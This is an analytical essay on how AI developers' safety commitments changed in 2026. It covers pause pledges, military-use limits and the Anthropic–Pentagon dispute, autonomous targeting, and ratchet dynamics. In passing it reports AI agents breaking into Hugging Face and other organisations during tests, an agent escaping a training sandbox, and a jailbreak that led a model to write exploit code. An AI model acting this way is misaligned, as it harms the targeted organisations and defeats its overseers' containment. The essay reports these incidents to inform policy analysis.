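The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. A panel of seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June. Five companies also answered a survey. Each panellist decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

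| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold. Some had made the pledge depend on competitors. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". The finding matches the texts well for Anthropic, which gave up an explicit pledge, and for Google DeepMind. It is less clear for OpenAI, whose 2025 framework has a more direct instruction to halt than the 2023 one, though the company can end the halt by writing its own standard.

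There are reasons to be cautious about the grades. The institute campaigns for stronger limits on AI, and some panellists lead advocacy groups. The indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and whether it answered the institute's survey. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. The grades also don't measure change very well. Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ after the company dropped its pledge, and its framework still received the highest grade of the nine.

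The cut-off date also matters, because the panel could not consider what OpenAI did with Astra in August. A company may act on a text that looks weak or fail to act on one that looks strong. Even so, the finding about the pause pledges depends little on the panel's opinions, since anyone can compare the old and new wording.

### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic's main defence is that a pause by one careful company could leave the world less safe. If it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose influence over policy and the chance to study the most advanced models. The company still says it wants everyone to slow down when the danger is great enough, but it no longer thinks it should promise to slow down alone.

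Part of this argument can be expressed as a formula. Suppose a share *m* of a paused model's use moves to a rival's model, and each use of the rival's model is *k* times as risky. The pause increases the total risk if *m* × *k* is greater than 1. If the rival's model is three times as risky, this happens when more than a third of the use moves.

But the first company to develop a newly dangerous ability may have no rival to lose users to. Attackers cannot get the ability elsewhere until another company catches up, so *m* is close to zero for the uses that matter most. Anthropic's new condition fits this logic, because a significant lead makes a lone pause useful. The weakness is that Anthropic itself decides whether it has such a lead, when deciding that it does would mean an expensive pause.

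Four developers might all prefer that everyone pause, but none would do so because each expected the other three to continue. A promise to stop if the others stop could solve this, provided someone could check that it was kept. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a joint pause, but on terms so demanding that no company has to move first, and without saying what would trigger the pause.

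OpenAI's delay in August 2026 is some evidence that a company can slow down alone for a short time. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted shared industry-wide standards but went ahead with the delay without them. However, a few weeks is too short to test Anthropic's worry about falling behind, which concerns pauses that might last much longer.

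### What caused the changes

Competition is the clearest cause of the rival clauses and of Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge, because the companies cited it as their reason. If Anthropic's argument is right, its new policy may be wiser than the old one, but competition does not make a model that would once have triggered a pause any less dangerous.

Better knowledge explains OpenAI's change to how it judges safeguards, Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation, and probably OpenAI's more realistic definition of critical cyber ability. It made some limits stricter and others looser, as one would expect if companies were learning and not simply looking for excuses. OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is harder to classify because its stated reason was a new definition of severe harm, which is a decision about what to worry about, not a discovery about persuasion.

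Rising capability is the most likely reason Anthropic changed its insider rule, just as a model came to require the protection. It also led OpenAI to rewrite its framework in 2026. According to Constantin, the company concluded that a document written mostly in 2023 no longer suited its models. Better models can be a good reason to rewrite a rule, because they expose its vague parts. They also make a strict rule more burdensome to keep, and outsiders cannot tell from the revised document which motive led to the change.

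Politics had a smaller and more mixed effect. Anthropic had hoped that governments would turn policies like its own into law, and it cited a political climate hostile to regulation among its reasons for version 3.0. Laws have also led companies to document more of their practices. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices met Californian and European requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Companies still choose the thresholds, but once a law requires them to publish and explain changes, an undisclosed revision can break the law as well as the company's own commitments.

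## Limits on military use of AI

A capability threshold matters only once a model can do something dangerous, but a limit on use can apply to any model. A company can forbid soldiers to aim weapons with a model that does it badly, and it can keep or lift that ban however good the model becomes. A company can also drop one kind of limit while keeping the other. In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, and two days later it refused to drop two limits on what the US military could do with its models.

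Test scores can't show whether anyone has crossed a limit on use. The evidence has to come from contracts and from what users did, and armed forces keep most of that secret.

### Policies that OpenAI, Meta and Google changed

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. That month the company published a shorter policy without the phrase, though it still banned people from using its services to develop or use weapons. OpenAI said the rewrite was meant to make the rules clearer. After the news site The Intercept noticed the missing words, the company said it was already working with the Pentagon's research agency on cyber security and wanted to allow such work. In December 2024, OpenAI agreed to help Anduril, a weapons maker, improve systems that defend against drones.

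Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use. Anyone can download Llama's weights, so Meta had no practical way to enforce the ban, and it mainly held back people who respected licences. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a tool on an older version of Llama.

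In 2018, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. The pledge followed employee protests against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google removed both promises in February 2025. Its executives wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI.

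All three changes were revisions, although OpenAI gave its reasons late. None of the companies justified its change by saying that a model had become safe enough for military work.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms of use. Defence customers could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a security risk at the time. It cleared Anthropic for top secret work and in July 2025 gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

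That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. He objected to surveillance on the grounds that AI makes things possible that existing law did not anticipate. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) notes that the Pentagon can already collect information ranging from people's social media posts to their concealed-carry permits.

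The Pentagon had practical objections. An official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) complained of a large grey area around both limits and said the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later testified that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception. An officer responding to an incoming missile would hardly have time to wait for an answer.

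On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or consider using the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He made the decision formal on 3 March, and the next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

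The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism of the government. She also found that the company did not fit the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which covers adversaries who might sabotage a system.

Anthropic lost the other case. The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. The second law also covers anyone who might "otherwise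 manipulate" a product. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority did not require malice. It was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) predicts that the court will agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had announced no decision by early December, so the second label still stood.

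The government kept some ties with Anthropic. In April, officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that a newer version, Mythos 5.2, was available to approved cyber security teams across the US public sector.

### How far Anthropic's limit held

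Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence against the premise that nobody refuses a step. The company knew the penalty, had three days to think about it and still declined. But it had already given way on most of its other restrictions, so its position had narrowed much more than the last refusal alone suggests.

Anthropic's refusal to sign the new clause did not guarantee that the military followed the old one. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Anthropic kept its promise not to authorise the two uses, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone in the military attempted them.

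The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a contract that permitted all lawful purposes. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These exclusions sound at least as strict as Anthropic's. But the contract extract that OpenAI published in February ruled out independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon can therefore weaken this limit by relaxing its own policy, even if OpenAI changes nothing.

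Few companies could have afforded to do what Anthropic did. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic estimates the ban cost it billions of dollars in business, and that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A small firm that sold mainly to the military might not have survived the first month of a similar ban.

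### From analysis to engagement

Both limits still allowed Claude to be used for most military work. AI can take on more of an attack in stages, and a company's ban on autonomous weapons usually applies only to the late stages.

| Stage | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Summarises reports and finds objects in images | What the information means and whether to act on it |
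| Recommendation | Lists and ranks targets, and may suggest weapons | Whether to attack each target |
| Supervised engagement | Selects targets and fires | Whether to intervene and stop it |
| Unsupervised engagement | Selects targets and fires without contact with an operator | When and where to launch it, and against what kind of target |

An armed force can move from using AI to recommend targets to using it to engage them without changing the software. Suppose an officer checks each recommended target for an hour and rejects one in ten. As the recommendations improve and the list gets longer, he spends five minutes on each target, then one minute, and rejects almost none. He still approves every strike, but the software now largely determines which targets are struck.

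In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 cited anonymous sources who said that officers in Gaza had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a militant. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said Lavender was a database that analysts used to compare intelligence sources. If the magazine's sources were right, a person approved each attack but sometimes had very little time to find a mistake.

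### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and developers must test them under realistic conditions. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

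The US government has told other countries that the appropriate level of "human judgment" depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that the phrase does not require manual control. A person therefore does not have to approve each target. This flexibility is sensible because a ship's automatic guns may have only seconds to stop a missile, and requiring a sailor to approve every shot could get the crew killed. Ships carried such guns long before language models existed.

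The same flexibility allows the directive's wording to cover increasingly broad uses. A commander might launch a drone to destroy any radar it finds in one valley within the next hour. She has judged the place, the time and the type of target. Later she might allow it a day, then a whole province, and add vehicles to its targets. She exercises some judgment every time, and the directive sets no limit on time or area beyond which that judgment stops being appropriate. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) adds that people do not even agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

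A rule can also weaken because too few people apply it. In 2021 the Pentagon set out six principles for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring of systems in use. In a 2026 GAO survey, four of ten officials working on AI projects said their requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the office that teaches staff about the principles had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February.

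GAO's findings resemble erosion more closely than any of the company decisions, because the principles stayed in place while the work to carry them out shrank. But ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon's leaders had also openly turned against caution, so some of the neglect may have been intentional. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. In September he began planning a separate command for autonomous warfare, due by October 2027 according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026).

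### AI in recent wars

The war with Iran began within days of the February ultimatum, while Claude was still part of the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google employees had protested against. McNamee, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that Maven provided targets and ranked them by priority in real time. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) cites CBS News and its unnamed sources as evidence that the military used Claude after Trump's order. The order allowed a six-month phase-out, so this use did not breach it.

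The reported use did not clearly breach Anthropic's terms either. Scientific American describes Claude as summarising information for the military without being able to fire a weapon. If people approved the targets, Claude was analysing or recommending, which Anthropic permitted. Adevărul reports that the military had also used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned that operation, but the company told the Pentagon before the ban that it had no objection to it.

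*When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, reports that US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, and credits AI with helping to achieve this speed. That is about one target every 86 seconds. If 20 officers had divided the approvals among themselves and worked all 24 hours, each could have spent about 29 minutes per target. With five officers, it would have been about seven minutes. The real figures may be very different, because planners probably chose many targets before the war started. To judge how much human review took place, an investigator would need to know when officers approved each target and how often they rejected one.

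Some reports have linked AI-assisted targeting to a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, but the link is contested. Claude's presence in Maven shows that the military had such a tool, but not that the tool selected the school. A building can also be hit because a database is out of date, an analyst misreads an image, or a weapon misses its target. Establishing the link would require records of who or what proposed the target, what evidence accompanied the proposal, and who approved it.

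Claims about the last stage come mainly from Ukraine, and these two are hard to verify. Homeland Security News Wire describes a June 2026 report that ten Ukrainian drones lost contact with their operators, then found and attacked targets on their own. The source was a Ukrainian drone developer, who has an interest in showing that the technology works. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian commanders concluded that it had been fully autonomous because they found cameras and an Nvidia chip in the wreckage but no antenna.

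If these accounts are right, jamming helps explain why people gave up control. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, which makes a drone that depends on the link useless. Better software makes autonomy possible, but jamming gives an army a reason to want it even when the software is poor.

### Arms races and acceptable risk

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an AI arms race with China has lowered the standard of safety for military systems. Their main comparison is with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later helped found formal risk analysis. Starr worked during a real arms race, yet he wanted to limit the danger from nuclear power to a level the public would accept. He proposed a maximum of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate risks and society should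 decide which to tolerate.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both jobs and use the fear of China to justify moving fast. The race could instead weaken the country if the military depends on systems that adversaries can manipulate or that fail in unexpected ways.

Google's stated reason for dropping its pledge fits this argument well. The Anthropic dispute fits only part of it, because Anthropic asked for more caution, citing reliability, and the government asked for less. The appeals court majority said that the president and the defence secretary must balance the risks. Those two officials answer to voters in a way that Amodei does not, but a contract clause drafted by officials falls well short of the public deliberation that Starr had in mind. OpenAI says that companies should help inform such decisions and has backed legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

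Supporters of military AI reply that it could save civilians. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, and it can check every target against a list of hospitals and schools. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot can hold its fire when unsure, because it has no life to protect. On this view, a high safety threshold may lead to more deaths if it keeps commanders using worse methods.

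Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard because AI systems fail in ways that people do not. For example, a flaw in a single model can repeat the same mistake across a thousand targets, while a thousand analysts would make different ones. Still, a commander choosing between a tired analyst and a program has to compare them. The comparison should include the number of strikes as well as the error in each. If an air force makes 100 strikes a day and kills an average of 0.4 civilians in each, 40 civilians die a day. If AI halves the deaths per strike but lets the air force make 300 strikes a day, 60 die. The case for the program is therefore convincing only if commanders use its greater accuracy to spare people and do not use its greater speed mainly to attack more targets.

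### Capability, contracts and politics

Judging by the dates, there is little evidence that companies changed their limits on military use because their models had improved. OpenAI dropped its general ban when its best model, GPT-4, was already ten months old. Meta changed its limits days after a report about China, and Google cited competition between countries. The Pentagon wanted the same clause in every AI contract, regardless of the model's capability.

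Competing models also had similar abilities in February 2026, yet their makers accepted different terms, with OpenAI signing and Anthropic refusing. Capability can't explain that difference, but the companies' values, finances and relations with the administration might.

Capability affected the limits indirectly, by making them matter. The Pentagon would not have fought over a model that could not summarise a report, and Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in the meeting where he threatened Anthropic. Once soldiers relied on Claude, removing it was slow. Scientific American reports that staff had to remove each connection separately, and that any replacement needed security approval before it could be used on a classified system. The Marine Corps moved faster than most and had decided by 20 March not to use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps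 will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

Greater ability also helped Anthropic keep its limits, because a supplier whose product the government badly wants can refuse more requests than a supplier that is easy to replace. Mythos was so useful for finding software flaws that officials kept working with a company they had called a threat. Michael described it as "a separate national security moment", in remarks that Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) repeats from CNBC.

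Further progress will affect Anthropic's limits on weapons and mass surveillance differently. Amodei based the weapons limit mostly on reliability, so a model that made fewer mistakes would weaken the case for it, and Anthropic could then lift it without contradicting its original reasoning. The case against mass surveillance gets stronger as models improve, because a better model can learn more about people from the same records. If Anthropic dropped the surveillance limit after a gain in capability, the explanation would have to be contractual or political.

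## Ratchets: which changes can be reversed, and how limits can be built to last

The Pentagon could not remove Claude from its classified systems immediately, even with an order from the president. Software is easier to adopt than to give up, which is one reason for the fifth premise of the small-steps argument, that accepted steps are hard to reverse. If that premise is wrong, people can restore an eroded limit as soon as they notice the erosion.

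### Ratchets and drift

A ratchet is a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn only one way. The word also means any process that is easy to move in one direction and hard or impossible to reverse. Drift describes how a limit moved, not whether anyone can move it back. If police ignore drivers who are 5 miles an hour over the speed limit, then 7, then 10, the limit has drifted, but a new police chief can restore the original limit in a day. A developer that publishes a powerful model's weights makes an irreversible change in one deliberate step, without any drift.

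The best-known account of a political ratchet concerns controls that grew stronger. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the US government took on new powers in the great crises of the twentieth century, gave up some of them afterwards, and never quite returned to its earlier path. The top rate of federal income tax, for example, rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918 and fell only to about 25 per cent in the later 1920s. Higgs thought the government kept some of its emergency powers partly because people who had lived under them no longer found them strange.

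Higgs saw this growth as a threat to freedom, but someone who wants strong limits on AI might welcome a similar ratchet. A frightening incident could lead to controls that partly survive after the fear has passed. To test the fifth premise, we therefore need to know whether tightened limits last, as well as whether loosened ones do.

### Why a loosened limit may stay loose

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of a change that can't be reversed, since people keep their copies whatever the developer later decides. The harm those copies can do may still change. A model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous as companies repair the flaws, and defenders can use newer models to speed up the repairs. But one that explains how to grow a virus stays about as dangerous until someone develops a vaccine or restricts the materials.

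A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, but this gets harder as customers come to depend on it. In the first week, they would lose only a novelty. A year later, a hospital may have built its appointment system around the model, and a software company may have let go of the staff who used to do the work. These customers would complain immediately, while most of the people a withdrawal would protect don't know they are at risk.

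A less obvious obstacle is marginal-risk reasoning, in which developers judge a release only by the risk it adds to what is already possible. Suppose a would-be attacker has a 2 per cent chance of success with a search engine and textbooks, and developers accept any release that adds no more than 3 percentage points. Five models come out in turn, each adding 2 points to the chance with the previous one. Every release passes, but the attacker's chance rises from 2 to 12 per cent.

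Now suppose rivals catch up and five companies sell models that each give the attacker a 12 per cent chance. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker switches to another and his chance stays at 12 per cent. Each company can truthfully tell its critics that withdrawing its model alone would achieve nothing, although withdrawing all five would return his chance to 2 per cent.

A single company is right to ask whether its own decision makes a difference, but a small marginal risk does not show that the total risk is acceptable. A government, or a group of companies acting together, can change what else is available, so it should compare the total risk with the original 2 per cent.

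### A toy model of competing safeguards

Several developers' policies let them relax their safeguards if a rival is less careful, which turns marginal-risk reasoning into a standing rule. Suppose three developers' safeguards score 8, 7 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each developer may relax to the level of its laxest rival. The first two drop to 5. Then a newcomer enters the market at 3, and the other three drop to 3 as well.

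If *s*ᵢ is the level of developer *i*, the rule allows each developer to move to min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ). A newcomer can lower this minimum, but no move the rule permits will raise it. If the newcomer then goes bankrupt, the other three developers stay at level 3, because each still has two rivals at that level. The process is a ratchet because the levels do not recover after the cause of the fall has gone.

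The model assumes that developers use the permission whenever they have it, but there is no public sign that any real developer has used it. The model also leaves out several forces that could push safeguards up again. The simplest is a law requiring a level of at least 6, which would also bind the newcomer. Under such a law, the rule would still pull a developer at 8 down to 6, but no lower.

Liability works through cost. Suppose each level of safeguards costs a developer $2 million a year, and at level *s* its model causes expected damage of $100 million divided by *s*. If courts make the developer pay for all the damage, its yearly cost in millions is

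2*s* + 100/*s*.

This comes to 39.3 at level 3 and is lowest at level 7, at 28.3. The developer would save money by raising its safeguards to level 7, whatever its rivals did. If victims could prove only half the damage, the cheapest level would fall to 5. Customers can also give developers a financial reason to raise safeguards, for instance if banks refuse to buy from any supplier below level 7. Developers can also raise safeguards after an incident, if they learn from it that they had underestimated the damage.

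Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, believes competition can push standards up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He claims that once a few recruits have done so, other companies become much more interested in those practices. If the three developers in the toy model matched their strictest rival, they would all end at 8.

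Some companies have matched each other's steps. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit outside evaluators, and Microsoft published a measurement of its own model's quality soon after OpenAI did. But both steps required far less sacrifice than holding back a model, so they are weak evidence that companies would copy a restraint that required a large one.

### Limits that tightened in 2026

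On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model yet. Three days later, according to *The AI Landscape* (aicentral, 2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access. Researchers at Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that got the model to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. The department acted under export controls, which restrict what foreigners can obtain. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone for 19 days.

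The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns* instead describes the order as a ban on releasing Anthropic's Mythos model to foreigners. In both accounts, the government acted by 12 June and relented on 30 June.

Anthropic accepted conditions in return. It added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, gave users only half their normal weekly allowance at first, and limited Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. The filter's success rate applies only to that technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would resist a new one.

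The suspension counts against the fifth premise, because it shows that a government can take back a model after release. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and few customers could have come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model after a year of use would be much harder.

Some of the government's control outlasted the emergency, as Higgs might have expected. In early July OpenAI was still limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 organisations that the government had vetted, and Google was in talks with officials before its own next launch. One cause was the Fable 5 order. Another was an executive order President Trump had signed on 2 June, which allowed developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release.

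OpenAI's restraint was voluntary. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it halted part of its training in August and wrote stricter rules for work on powerful models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, as saying that the requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see". In September an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and later said that the pause had "a real competitive cost".

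At the end of September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The model had done worse in safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI researchers had raised concerns and that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

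The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is one of the clearest cases of an AI company refusing a small step. The refusal seems to have resulted from a comparison with the last accepted model, which is the kind of comparison that erodes limits according to the small-steps argument. Reviewers who compare each model only with its predecessor can still reject one that is less safe. They are more likely to miss a series of models that grow steadily more powerful while behaving about as safely.

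OpenAI's technical progress continued. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the company published measurements of GPT-6.2 and a still stronger internal model in November, although it may have done some of that training before the September pause. Shelving the product did not limit what OpenAI would build next.

### Whether tightening waits for harm

| When (2026) | What tightened | What came first |
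|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic kept Mythos from general release | Its own tests of the model's hacking ability |
| June | US order against Fable 5 | Amazon's report of a jailbreak |
| August | OpenAI's training pause and stricter rules | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results |
| September | OpenAI's second pause | An agent's escape from a sandbox |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests |
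| November | Anthropic delayed a training run | No particular incident, according to Amodei |

Companies and governments did not always wait for harm, and none of these decisions followed a catastrophe. Usually, though, they had seen a model do something dangerous, either in a test or in the real world. Laboratories can demonstrate hacking by letting a model attack an imitation network, but they cannot safely stage an epidemic. Developers may therefore have to tighten limits on biological risk with weaker evidence or wait until someone gets hurt.

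Incidents can lead to tighter limits only if people find out about them. KTVU reports that Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test, and that Google disclosed this in September after the *Wall Street Journal* inquired. When Anthropic staff reviewed 141,000 test runs, they discovered that the company's models had broken into three organisations. For several months, other companies could not change their rules in response to these incidents.

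Most of the decisions in the table also took nothing away from existing users. GPT-6.1 Astra had no customers, and neither did a model that Anthropic had not begun to train. The one exception was Fable 5, which the government had to order off the market and which returned in under three weeks. The record therefore supports a modified fifth premise, that developers can refuse the next gain in capability fairly easily but rarely withdraw one that their customers already have.

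### Limits that can change without wearing away

A limit that nobody can change would not erode, but nobody could correct its mistakes. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares companies' early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a firm releases to find out what is wrong with it. He thinks well-researched rules could take decades. He suggests that critics worry less about a lack of rigour and ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it eventually resolves the open questions.

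Karnofsky is right that early rules will contain mistakes, but the number of revisions doesn't show whether a framework is improving or eroding. A company that loosened its framework every six months would also make many revisions. A good design has to let a company correct mistakes while making it hard to loosen a rule just because it has become inconvenient.

#### A cumulative budget

Reviewers could keep the original baseline and add up every increase since. In the example with the attacker, a regulator could allow a total rise of 6 percentage points above the original 2 per cent. The first three models would use up the allowance. The fourth would need better safeguards, or the regulator would have to raise the allowance openly and explain why.

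All developers would have to share one budget. If five companies each had their own 6 points, attackers could gain far more than intended. The regulator would also need reliable estimates of each increase, which nobody can yet provide.

#### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can keep old results and notice a change that staff have got used to. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Outsiders could not have calculated this from Anthropic's public releases.

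Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. But thezvi observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have withheld some of that access, partly to protect intellectual property. Embedded evaluators also can't stop a release. They can only make a bad decision more embarrassing, and only if the company doesn't control what they publish.

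#### Consent and delay

A stronger arrangement requires someone outside management to agree before the company loosens a limit. OpenAI's restructuring agreements contain something close to this. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors those agreements, explains that the nonprofit appoints the directors of OpenAI's business and can remove them. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also require the business to reduce a risk. This power helps only if the committee is willing to use it against the business.

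If companies need consent to loosen a rule but not to tighten it, the arrangement is itself a ratchet and could leave them with rules that no longer make sense. Knowing this, they might promise less to begin with. A milder remedy would be a delay, where a company could loosen a rule whenever it liked but the looser version would apply only to models whose training started after the change.

The US Constitution treats congressional pay similarly. Members can vote to change their salaries, but the change takes effect only after the next election. Under such a rule, Anthropic could not have narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing the first model the standard covered.

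#### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy" in a particular context. Engineers have long used them in industries where accidents can kill many people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

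Suppose a developer claims that a new model adds an acceptable amount of cyber risk. The safety case might divide this into smaller claims, each supported by test results, for example that filters stop 80 per cent of attackers and that the rest gain no more than five percentage points. If the next safety case raised the five points to eight, or measured them from a different baseline, a reviewer could see the change and ask why.

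A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had already assumed it was safe because Nimrods had flown for over 30 years. They made the same inference from past success as the space shuttle's managers, and the formal argument hid it. A safety case needs a reader who looks for weak points and has the authority to reject the case.

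#### Law

Law can hold every company to the same minimum standard, including the newcomer in the toy model. But legislators are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares politics to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. This slowness helps once a good limit is in place, because companies can't quickly get it loosened, but it also means that an outdated limit takes a long time to update.

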